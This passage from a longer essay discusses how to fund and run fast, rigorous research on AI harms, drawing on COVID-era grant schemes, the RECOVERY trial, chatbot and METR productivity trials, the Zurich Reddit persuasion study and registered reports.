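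UKRI also ran out of money it was free to spend. On 23 July 2020 its executive committee approved a request to move £177 million into pandemic research. The Treasury did not agree until 28 September, and released only £120 million. The delay held up well over 100 provisionally successful applications. According to Times Higher Education's *Covid recovery projects held up for months by red tape*, the government rejected criticism of its part in the delays and said the money had come in good time. A fund for AI harms would avoid this kind of delay if its budget were approved before an emergency.

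A second study, *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023), found that 70% of surveyed award holders had reached their outcomes faster than in earlier projects. Papers from the funded projects also had significantly higher citation scores than other British research on COVID-19. Both comparisons offer some evidence, but neither isolates the effect of fast funding. Researchers generally were working faster in 2020, and UKRI's largest open call funded only 12.8% of applications, so its winners were probably stronger than average to begin with.

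Award holders said they could start quickly and get their results adopted because they already knew the officials or doctors who would use them. Almost all the projects that the evaluators studied in detail had benefited from earlier UKRI investment. If a fund opens only after a new AI harm appears, few teams will have those connections, so funders have to spend some of the money for fast research years before the research is needed.

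### The AI Security Institute's "fast grants"

On 22 May 2024 the UK government announced a grant programme for AI research in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). The institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Systemic safety means protecting the services and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, rather than making the models safer.

By the time the call opened on 15 October 2024, the programme's name no longer included the word "fast". The call closed on 26 November. In its launch notice, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (2024), the UK government promised to confirm the winners at the end of January 2025 and award the first grants in February. The AI Security Institute announced the winners on 3 April (*Updates on AISI's work*), 316 days after the programme was first announced, 170 days after the call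 opened and 128 days after the deadline. Winners may have heard privately before April, but judging by the public dates, the "fast" grants took about as long to decide as an ordinary UKRI application.

The selection process probably explains the delay. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000. The programme had about one reviewer for every two applications, while Fast Grants had one for every 300. Almost half the time between the first announcement and the awards passed before applications opened.

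| Scheme | Applications | Who assessed them | Promised decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, 2020 | Over 6,000 | 20 reviewers | 48 hours | 48 hours at first, then up to two weeks |
| UKRI pandemic calls, 2020–21 | Over 6,300 | Peer reviewers and panels | Two weeks, later six | At most 40% within six weeks; over a third took more than ten |
| AISI systemic safety grants, 2024–25 | Over 300 | 150 reviewers, a panel, then AISI | About nine weeks after the deadline | About 18 weeks after the deadline |

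AISI had little reason to rush, because it was trying to build a new research field and its call covered risks over the next two to five years. The projects were to run for about 12 months, which puts their results in 2026, about two years after the first announcement. One of the 20, led by Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham, studies how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. It could help later researchers work faster, but a regulator facing a new harm in 2024 would have had no results from the scheme in time.

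### Schemes opened since 2025

Recent public money for AI safety has mostly gone to technical problems. The UK government opened AISI's Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 and promised applicants an answer within 12 weeks. The fund supports work on protecting AI systems from misuse and keeping them under human oversight. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

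Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay into the AI Safety Fund together with several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now concentrates on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to AI safety and security.

All three are a poor fit for a researcher who wants to find out within a month whether a new chatbot feature is hurting its users. NSF has archived its call on AI in schools. The closest match is still the general RAPID model, in which a programme officer can approve a short proposal at any time of year.

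### Money from AI companies

An independent organization, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the AI Safety Fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the same four companies, took over. The companies' link to the fund's manager would matter a great deal for a study of whether one company's chatbot had made its users ill, though it matters little for a project that helps all of them secure their models.

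Company money can distort research even if nobody interferes with a study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes "industrial selection", in which a company finds honest scientists whose methods or views happen to suit it, pays for their work and leaves them alone. Suppose a harm is real and 100 teams are studying it. Half use long studies that detect the harm 80% of the time, and half use short trials that detect it 20% of the time. If each team runs one study, 50 out of 100 will find harm. If a company then pays every short-trial team to run two more, 70 out of 200 will find it, so the share falls from 50% to 35% even though no scientist has changed a method or hidden a result.

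Company grants also help scientists publish more, win promotion and earn other funders' trust. A funder who relies on reputation to decide quickly may therefore favour scientists whom a company picked years earlier.

The same article gives an example of how standards of proof can shift with the question. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits of Facebook to well-being, they accepted results at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, done in collaboration with Meta, used a stricter standard, correcting for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. This result was significant before the correction (p = 0.015) but not after it (p = 0.076), and the researchers treated it as no effect. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but even the corrected value would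 have met the threshold used for benefits.

Industry funding has a longer record in medicine and tobacco research. Studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report better results for treatments than other studies do, and scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Technology researchers also have lenient norms for disclosing company support, so readers may not be able to take it into account.

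Refusing all company money would shrink an already small pool of funding. It would be better for companies to pay into a common fund and have no part in choosing projects, reading drafts or renewing grants. Their contributions should be compulsory or fixed for several years, because a company that can stop paying after a bad result still has influence. Private donors need similar scrutiny. Elon Musk's donation to Fast Grants raised no obvious conflict of interest for virus research, but a fund with the same donors could not credibly pay for a study of Grok, his company's chatbot.

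### Favouritism and speed

Fast funders tend to choose people they know about. The founders of Fast Grants did not score applicants' institutions and expected to help scientists outside the famous universities, but a large fraction of their grants went to people at the top 20. Mills attributes the fund's success to backing researchers with a productive history. He may be right about a virus, which many established laboratories could start studying immediately. But research on AI harms is newer, and the person who first notices a harm may be a school counsellor or a content moderator with no publications.

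Some protections take almost no time. Applicants can leave their names off a two-page form, as in the British scheme that Technopolis evaluated. A funder can publish the names of everyone it pays, the reason for each choice and any connection between the applicant and the person who decided. It can also draw lots among the applications that pass a basic check. The AI Safety Institute told applicants in its guide *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) that it might choose the shortlist partly at random.

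### What funders ask for in return

Fast Grants asked its recipients for little more than freely available preprints and a one-paragraph update each month. AISI requires its grant holders to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence. NSF's call on AI in schools required a briefing paper and a forum presentation.

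All three therefore required researchers to make their findings public. None listed preregistration among its conditions, and requiring researchers to share findings is weaker than requiring them to share the underlying data. In their hurry, funders have been more lenient than they need to be. Registering a plan for a small study takes a day or two, and a funder can ask for it after approving the grant, while the researcher waits for the money or for ethics approval. Data from private conversations can't just be posted online, but the researcher can deposit them in a secure archive and publish the code. The funder can hold back the last 10% of the grant until the researcher has done both, without delaying the start of the study.

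## Testing cause and effect in weeks or months

A funder can approve a grant in two days, but the researcher still has to find out whether the product causes the harm. The surest way is a randomised trial. Its length depends mostly on how many people it needs and how long each must take part.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often express the size of an effect as a standardised difference, d. This is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and a chatbot raises the average by 2 points. Then d is 0.2, and a randomly chosen chatbot user will be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot has no effect.

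For a trial with two equal groups, a 5% significance test and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 is how many standard errors apart the groups must be to count as significantly different. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the result. The 0.84 is the number of extra standard errors needed to give the trial an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

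| True effect (d) | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A two-group trial of 120 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or larger. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, the trial has a 19% chance of detecting it.

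Small effects can still matter for products with many users. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and a chatbot with 100 million users raises their loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations (d = 0.1), about 600,000 more of them will score as high as the loneliest 2.3% did before.

Researchers can use fewer people without losing reliability by measuring everyone before the trial starts. Adjusting for the earlier score multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the scores before and after. With a correlation of 0.7, a trial looking for an effect size (d) of 0.2 needs about 200 people per group instead of 393.

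Recruiting people at higher risk also reduces the number of participants a trial needs when the outcome is an event such as a death or a hospital admission. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* reports that a trial of a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter needs 2,005 patients per group if 10% of untreated patients die, but only 356 if 40% do. Results from high-risk people may not hold for everyone else.

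### Small trials in the pandemic

When researchers rushed to test COVID-19 treatments, many of their trials were small. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors et al., 2020) counted nearly 700 trials registered or published in the first 100 days of 2020. The median trial aimed to recruit about 120 people. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs about 1,800 patients, fifteen times as many, to detect a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. More than half of the trials did not list death as an outcome, though, and trials of other outcomes can sometimes be smaller.

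The trials also overlapped. Janiaud and colleagues found 110 that tested the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on its own. If all 110 had finished and the drug did nothing, five or six would have produced a significant result by chance, and about half of those would have favoured the drug. But by 6 July only 35 of all the trials were complete, and the median trial among the 112 that gave recruitment details had reached 15% of its target.

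*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) checked whether 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 did not repeat an earlier one, had a good design and could recruit enough people. Of the 194 trials that could be judged on all three criteria, 29.9% met them all.

That figure is probably too harsh. To count as well designed, a trial had to be double-blind, so that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was receiving the treatment. Of the 210 trials whose design Hutchinson and colleagues assessed, 110 did not meet this requirement. Without it, between 76% and 85% would have passed on design instead of 44%. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. The RECOVERY trial, which changed treatment around the world, was not blinded and would have failed the test.

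It is also unclear whether haste made the trials worse. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) compared 818 registered COVID-19 trials with 844 drug trials chosen at random from 2019. The COVID-19 trials were more likely to have a comparison group (87% against 75%) and to assign patients by chance (82% against 70%). They were also slightly larger, with a median of 100 participants against 80. In a second comparison, with trials of similar illnesses, the advantage disappeared and the COVID-19 trials used blinding less often. Smith and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. They studied registered plans, which may differ from what the researchers did.

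It seems that medical trials were already too small before the pandemic, and that researchers then ran many more of them without coordinating. The same could easily happen with research on AI harms. If fifteen teams each run a 120-person trial of a chatbot with a different questionnaire, none of them will learn much. If they agree beforehand on one questionnaire and one trial length, they can pool the data from all 1,800 participants.

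### The RECOVERY trial

Britain's RECOVERY trial, led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford, enrolled a large number of COVID-19 patients in a single study. Hospitals randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several existing drugs. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, was one of the first four drugs tested, although many treatment guidelines advised against steroids at the time.

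The RECOVERY trial's investigators started drafting the protocol, the document that sets out a trial's methods, on 9 March 2020 (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*). They applied for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. By 14 May they had enrolled 10,000 patients. They announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 99 days after they started the protocol. The National Health Service (NHS) recommended the drug within four hours of the announcement (University of Oxford, *RECOVERY Trial*).

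The final figures, from Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), cover 2,104 patients who were assigned dexamethasone and 4,321 who received usual care.

| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Overall, dexamethasone cut the death rate by about 17%, with a 95% range of 7% to 25%. A 120-person trial would have had less than a 7% chance of detecting that difference, barely more than its 5% chance of a false alarm. The trial was also large enough to show that the benefit went to patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Patients who needed neither may have done worse on the drug, though that difference could be due to chance. A trial of a chatbot feature also needs to be large enough to compare groups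 of users, because a feature that helps most users could still harm those who are already unwell.

RECOVERY's speed came from removing delays that did not affect the answer.

| Usual delay | How the RECOVERY team reduced it |
|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | Adapted one from a 1988 trial of heart-attack treatments, in two days |
| Waiting for approval | Six days from application to first patient |
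| Building the software | Three developers produced the main systems in 72 hours and had nearly finished testing them within a week |
| Enrolling patients | A two-page information sheet, and about five minutes to enter and randomise each patient after consent |
| Collecting outcomes | One main outcome (death within 28 days), one follow-up form and routine health records |
| Reporting | Eight days from the end of recruitment to the announcement |

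The protocol details come from the James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests of treatments. The details of the software and enrolment come from Oxford Population Health, the department that coordinated the trial. Ed Juszczak, a statistician there, said that the reviews were still suitably robust and that the applications simply had not had to wait in a queue.

The team kept its 28-day period for counting deaths and did not settle for fewer patients. Wilkinson reported in *RECOVERY trial* (April 2020) that Landray knew researchers had set up their Ebola trials too slowly to be ready before the outbreak passed. Horby told Wilkinson that small trials often lead doctors to drop drugs with modest benefits that the trials were too small to show.

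Other countries could not easily copy the RECOVERY trial, because it relied on resources Britain already had: research nurses in hospitals, a national network for running trials and a health service with linked records. Britain's chief medical officers also wrote to every hospital trust urging them to take part. On some days in April 2020, the trial enrolled more than 400 patients. A chatbot may have millions of users who could take part in a trial, but usually only the company that runs it can randomise them all by changing its software.

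### Looking at the results early

Trials often recruit people over several months, and researchers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But each time they check the accumulating results, they add to the risk of a false alarm. If a team tests for significance at the 5% level five times during a trial and stops at the first positive result, its false-alarm rate is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

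Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. Under Stuart Pocock's rule, a team that plans five looks uses a threshold of about 1.6% each time, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. The trial then needs about 23% more people if it runs to the end. Another approach is to stop early only for a difference of at least three standard errors. The final test can then stay close to the usual 5% threshold, and the trial needs hardly any extra people.

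RECOVERY's data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who alone could see the results, took this second approach. It met every two weeks in the first months and planned to recommend stopping for benefit only if the reduction in deaths reached 3 to 3.5 standard errors. Sandercock and colleagues, who served on the committee or prepared its analyses, calculated that with that threshold even twenty looks at the results would barely affect the false-alarm rate.

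The rule mattered on 28 May, when dexamethasone appeared to cut deaths by 14%, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors, but there were signs of harm among patients who did not need oxygen. The committee let the trial continue, and a firm result came less than three weeks later.

A similar rule could save time in a study of AI harm. Suppose a team plans for 393 people per group to detect a d of 0.2, and checks the results after each fifth of the participants finish. If the true effect is 0.4, the difference has about a 70% chance of exceeding three standard errors by the second check, when only 40% of participants have finished. To protect participants, the team should set a lower bar for stopping when early results suggest that they are coming to harm.

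Outsiders should also not see early results. On 22 May 2020 the Lancet published a study of hospital records that linked hydroxychloroquine to a 34% higher death rate, and Britain's medicines regulator told the RECOVERY investigators to stop giving it to new patients. The data monitoring committee reviewed the trial's data over a holiday weekend and refused to show the regulator the unblinded death figures, and recruitment continued. By 4 June the trial had effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, and the Lancet study was retracted the next day. If RECOVERY had stopped in May, doctors would have been left with a false finding and no reliable answer. In a chatbot trial, the chatbot's maker should not see interim results either, because it could change the product or withdraw its help.

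### Trials of AI products

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an early trial of how chatbots affect well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use (2025)* reports that 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

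People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. They also did not include a group without a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot but could not show whether using a chatbot makes people lonelier than not using one.

The trial divided 981 people among nine combinations of three kinds of chatbot and three kinds of conversation, leaving about 109 people in each. Comparing two of these groups can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.38 or larger. Comparing all the text users with all the users of one voice, about 327 people on each side, lowers the threshold to 0.22. Researchers designing a quick trial should therefore test one question with two groups, unless they can recruit thousands of people.

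The research organisation METR used a different design to study how AI affects programmers' speed, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR had 16 programmers work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed, instead of the people who could use it. Each programmer therefore worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers mattered much less.

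The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI. A survey would have been quicker, but it would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. That is a good reason not to settle questions about AI harm by asking users whether a product has affected them.

Randomising tasks works only if the effect ends with the task. A programmer can work without AI on Tuesday after using it on Monday, but loneliness caused by a month of conversations would carry over. The result also comes from only 16 people, so even a large number of tasks gives little evidence of how well it applies to other programmers.

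METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were probably those on which AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure.

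*Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that METR called its February 2026 results "very weak evidence" because of such selection effects. The review also says that the estimate for the original programmers barely changed, but this seems to be a misreading of a minus sign. METR's announcement put the change in their working time at −18%, meaning that they were faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The estimate for new recruits was 4% faster. METR decided to change the study's design and considered options including short, intensive experiments and set tasks.

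The chance to run a simple trial of a product's harms can disappear once people depend on the product, because those who agree to give it up for a month will differ from those who refuse. A trial that starts soon after launch is faster and less prone to this bias.

### Models that change during a trial

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of how much AI helps people with a task. The experts' 16 trials had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven examined whether AI could help someone do serious damage, for example with a biological weapon. A 110-person trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, so if a trial that size finds no significant help, that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

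The experts' most distinctive problem was that the model could change while they were studying it. One expert planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that the same model had started refusing requests it used to accept, and the team had lost access to the older version. The expert said a three-month trial would be "comparing apples and oranges".

Paskov and colleagues explain that the damage a model update does to a study depends on who receives it. If everyone gets the update on the same day and the groups run side by side, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product rather than of one version. If some participants get the update before others, the comparison may be biased. Researchers should therefore enrol both groups at the same time and record which version each person uses every day.

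The best solution is for the developer to keep a fixed version available until the trial ends. Outsiders can sometimes get one through a developer's programming interface, but they have to build their own chatbot around it, which lacks the memory, safety filters and other features of the real product. For a harm that arises from those features, testing the real product may be more useful, even if it changes during the trial.

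The experts also worried about people in the comparison group secretly using AI, since a chatbot is easier to get than a trial drug. Some researchers blocked websites or lent out restricted laptops. Others let participants admit to cheating after the trial without losing their payment. Cheating makes the groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect. If 20% of the comparison group use the chatbot just as the other group does, a true d of 0.2 will look like 0.16, and the trial will need about 56% more people to detect it.

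Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations can affect their answers. A person who has read that chatbots cause loneliness may report feeling lonely. This problem is more serious here than it was for RECOVERY, which counted deaths. It is a reason to combine questionnaires with other data, such as records of sleep, school attendance or time spent messaging friends.

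### Keeping a trial ready

RECOVERY was a platform trial. From the start, its protocol let investigators add a treatment, or drop one that had failed, without designing another trial. They also compared several drugs at once with a single comparison group, which was twice as large as each treatment group.

Researchers on AI harms could prepare a similar standing protocol before they know which product it will test. It would specify the questionnaire, the number of participants, the length of the trial, the rule for stopping early and the analysis code, and leave a blank for the feature. A journal could review it and promise to publish the result whatever it is. When reports of a new harm appeared, the team would fill in the feature and send only the changes for approval.

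The team would also need a panel of people who had already agreed to take part in studies like this, filled in the main questionnaire and given researchers permission to use their records. Their earlier answers would reduce the number of participants needed, as described above. For studies of teenagers, the team could get parents' consent before an emergency.

With all of this in place, a trial of a chatbot feature could take about seven weeks: one to approve the changes, one to assign people, four for them to use the product and one to analyze the results. That is well within the limit of about 3.7 months from the earlier example. A trial that began with a grant application, a new ethics form and a search for participants would usually take longer than that limit.

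A standing panel has weaknesses. People who join one may be more comfortable with technology, or have more free time, than other users. Repeated questionnaires about loneliness may also change how they think about it. Heavy users, who are most likely to suffer harm, may be scarce. The panel also needs funding in quiet years, when it produces few results. Seven weeks is still too short to detect slow harms, although the team can keep following the same people afterwards.

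### Natural experiments

Researchers sometimes don't need to run a trial because something else has already divided people into groups. Companies often release a new feature to some countries or customers before others. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that, since companies do this anyway, coordinating the order with academics would take little extra effort. If a company chose the order at random, the release would be a randomised trial. Researchers could also use the A/B tests that companies already run.

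When the rollout order is not random, researchers can compare changes over time. Suppose a chatbot gains a memory feature in one country in March and in a similar country in June. If calls to crisis lines rise by 8% in the first country from March to June, and by 3% in the second, the feature may account for the 5-point difference. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can check whether calls moved together in earlier years, but they cannot rule out a separate cause, such as a celebrity's suicide in one country.

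Italy's privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline in the country at the end of March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on the website GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy looked for ways around the ban. The economists released their paper within weeks of the ban because GitHub had already recorded the data.

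The method works less well for harms that affect few people. If 10% of a population uses a feature and it raises their risk of some outcome by 20%, the national figure rises by only 2%, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. Records that show who used the feature avoid this dilution, but usually only the company has them.

### Ethics approval

A quick trial still needs ethics approval, and a University of Zurich trial of AI persuasion on Reddit shows what can happen when the ethics review has too little power. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, without telling the users or the moderators. Some accounts pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another AI model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics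 from their earlier posts to tailor the argument.

The researchers said that people had to be unaware of the test for it to be realistic. They told the forum's moderators afterwards, and the moderators complained publicly in April 2025. The moderators pointed out that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed.

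A university ethics committee had considered the project in April 2024, about seven months before the first comment, so haste was not the cause. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers also switched to tailoring arguments to individuals without consulting it again.

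A fast review must be able to refuse permission, and researchers must report any change that affects the risk to participants. A standing protocol makes fast review easier, because the committee can spend weeks on the difficult questions in advance and then a day or two on each amendment. The RECOVERY trial obtained written consent from every patient or a representative during an epidemic, using a two-page form.

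The Zurich team could also have asked for consent without ruining the experiment. It could have recruited forum users who agreed that some replies they received over the next month might come from an AI, without telling them which ones. These users would have been somewhat more suspicious than ordinary users, but recruiting them would probably have taken only a few weeks.

Researchers should not give people a product to find out whether it injures them. They can instead recruit people who already use it and randomly assign half to stop using it or to switch off one feature. This exposes nobody to new risks from the product, but researchers should still watch for distress among people who lose an AI companion they rely on.

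The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results of its four months of data collection.

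## Agreeing the method before the results: registered reports

A trial of a chatbot usually measures several outcomes, and each one is another chance to find an effect that does not exist. Suppose the chatbot is harmless and a team tests five unrelated outcomes, such as loneliness, sleep and school attendance, each at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that all five do is 77% (0.95⁵). The team therefore has a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result, and with 20 outcomes the chance is 64%.

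Real outcomes are usually related (lonely people often sleep badly, for example), which makes the risk smaller than 23%. But the team can also leave out people who barely used the chatbot, look only at teenagers, or compare the groups after two weeks instead of four. Trying analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking, and a researcher can do it without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who wants a product to look safe can do the reverse and report only the outcomes that did not change.

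These choices affect how much a regulator should learn from a study. The regulator in the earlier example put the probability of harm at 0.3. A significant result from a study with one outcome, 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate should raise that to 0.87. If the team could choose which of five unrelated outcomes to report, and a real harm would affect only one of them, a significant result should raise it only to about 0.61.

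The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a team with five outcomes tests each at 1%. The team then needs about 49% more people to keep 80% power for each outcome. The correction works only if the team reports every test it ran, because readers can't tell a team that ran five and reported one from a team that ran one.

Journals can create a similar problem even if every team is careful. Suppose 100 teams study a harmless feature and five get a significant result by chance. If journals publish those five and only ten of the other 95, a third of the published papers will report an effect.

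### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses and analysis plan, which the researchers make before they see the data. Anyone can then count the planned tests and check whether the paper reports them all. Often nobody checks, and many papers depart from their plans.

*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science papers from 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of the preregistered papers and 56.7% of the others. The gap may be small partly because 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis gave one that was missing from the registration or differed from the registered version.

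Brain research has a similar record. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that a team led by Peter Clayson of the University of South Florida found 385 registered plans for studies that used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Some of the plans were registered reports. Of the 385, 92 had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers followed their plans completely. Clayson thinks busy researchers probably neglect to report small changes, and does not suspect fraud.

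Supporters of preregistration have also made this mistake. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that 86% of four laboratories' attempts to replicate 16 new findings had succeeded, compared with an average of 50% in earlier projects. They credited preregistration, large samples and openness. The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had stated that both were preregistered. According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer's *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique that led to the investigation, the project originally set out to study something other than replicability.

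The 86% figure is therefore not evidence that preregistration works. But critics could expose the problem because the project's files were public. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a reviewer in the journal's investigation describes searching those files for the pilot studies' preregistrations and finding only a handful. She also notes that one of the project's authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes both preregistration and registered reports.

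### What reviewers may reject at each stage

In a registered report, reviewers check the plan while there is still time to change the study. The psychologist Christopher Chambers of Cardiff University helped introduce the format in 2013 at the journal *Cortex*, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the process. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the plan satisfies them, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the findings sensibly. The researchers then register the plan and do the study. At Stage 2, they submit the finished paper.

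| | Reviewers may object to | Reviewers may not object to |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, before the research | An unimportant or badly framed question; vague hypotheses; too few participants; a weak design or analysis | Nothing is off limits, because there are no results yet |
| Stage 2, after the research | Unjustified departures from the plan; failure of a quality check agreed at Stage 1; conclusions that go beyond the evidence | The results themselves; the question or method they have already approved; the absence of extra analyses that the authors' conclusions don't need |

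As a quality check in a chatbot trial, researchers might use usage logs to confirm that people told to switch off a feature did so. The journal can reject the paper if too few complied, as long as the plan set the minimum in advance.

If a reviewer finds a flaw in the approved method at Stage 2, the authors will usually only have to discuss it in the paper. The three journals where Chambers edited registered reports rejected none at Stage 2. A flaw that reviewers miss at Stage 1 will therefore almost certainly be published.

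Reviewers seem to follow these rules fairly well. On the Registered Reports Community Feedback page for *Royal Society Open Science*, six of 12 authors said Stage 2 reviewers had reopened approved parts of their paper to a minor extent. None said this had happened to a major extent, or that anyone had pressed them to change those parts inappropriately.

Authors can still report things they did not plan to look for, but they have to label them as exploratory. If a trial on loneliness reveals that some participants stopped taking their medication, the paper can include this, and readers will know from the label that it needs a further test.

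The format doesn't protect against a weak plan. A company could propose a short trial of an outcome that its product is unlikely to affect, and in-principle acceptance would guarantee publication of the reassuring result. Stage 1 reviewers are the main protection. Chambers and Tzavella tell them to check whether researchers intend to treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect, because showing no effect requires a different kind of test.

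### Evidence that the format reduces bias

If registered reports reduce p-hacking and selective publication, they should contain more failed predictions than ordinary papers, and four comparisons found that they do. *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* (Allen and Mehler, 2019) analysed 113 of the 127 registered reports it collected and compared the results with earlier estimates for the scientific literature. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each registered report with the first in each of a random sample of psychology papers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a Cardiff doctoral thesis, matched registered reports with ordinary papers from the same journals and period. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered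 reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a sports science study that was itself a registered report, did the same.

| Study | What it compared | Unsupported hypotheses, registered reports | Unsupported hypotheses, ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Mehler | 296 hypotheses in 113 registered reports, against published estimates | 60.5% | 5–20% |
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers | 56% | 4% |
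| O'Mahony | 170 registered reports, each matched with two ordinary papers | 51% | 17% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 41 hypotheses in 10 registered reports, 162 in 59 ordinary papers | 46% | 21% |

The gap is 52 percentage points in the study by Scheel and colleagues, which did not match papers by journal, and 34 and 25 points in the two studies that did. Differences in subject or journal therefore probably explain part of the largest gap. When Tsai and colleagues looked only at first hypotheses, they found a smaller gap of 16 points, which was not statistically significant in a sample with ten registered reports.

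Other differences could explain some of the remaining gap. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their study whatever the result may test riskier ideas, and those who choose this format may be more careful than average. Replications, which often fail, made up about half of the hypotheses that Allen and Mehler counted, but they cannot explain most of the gap because 54.5% of the hypotheses in original research also failed.

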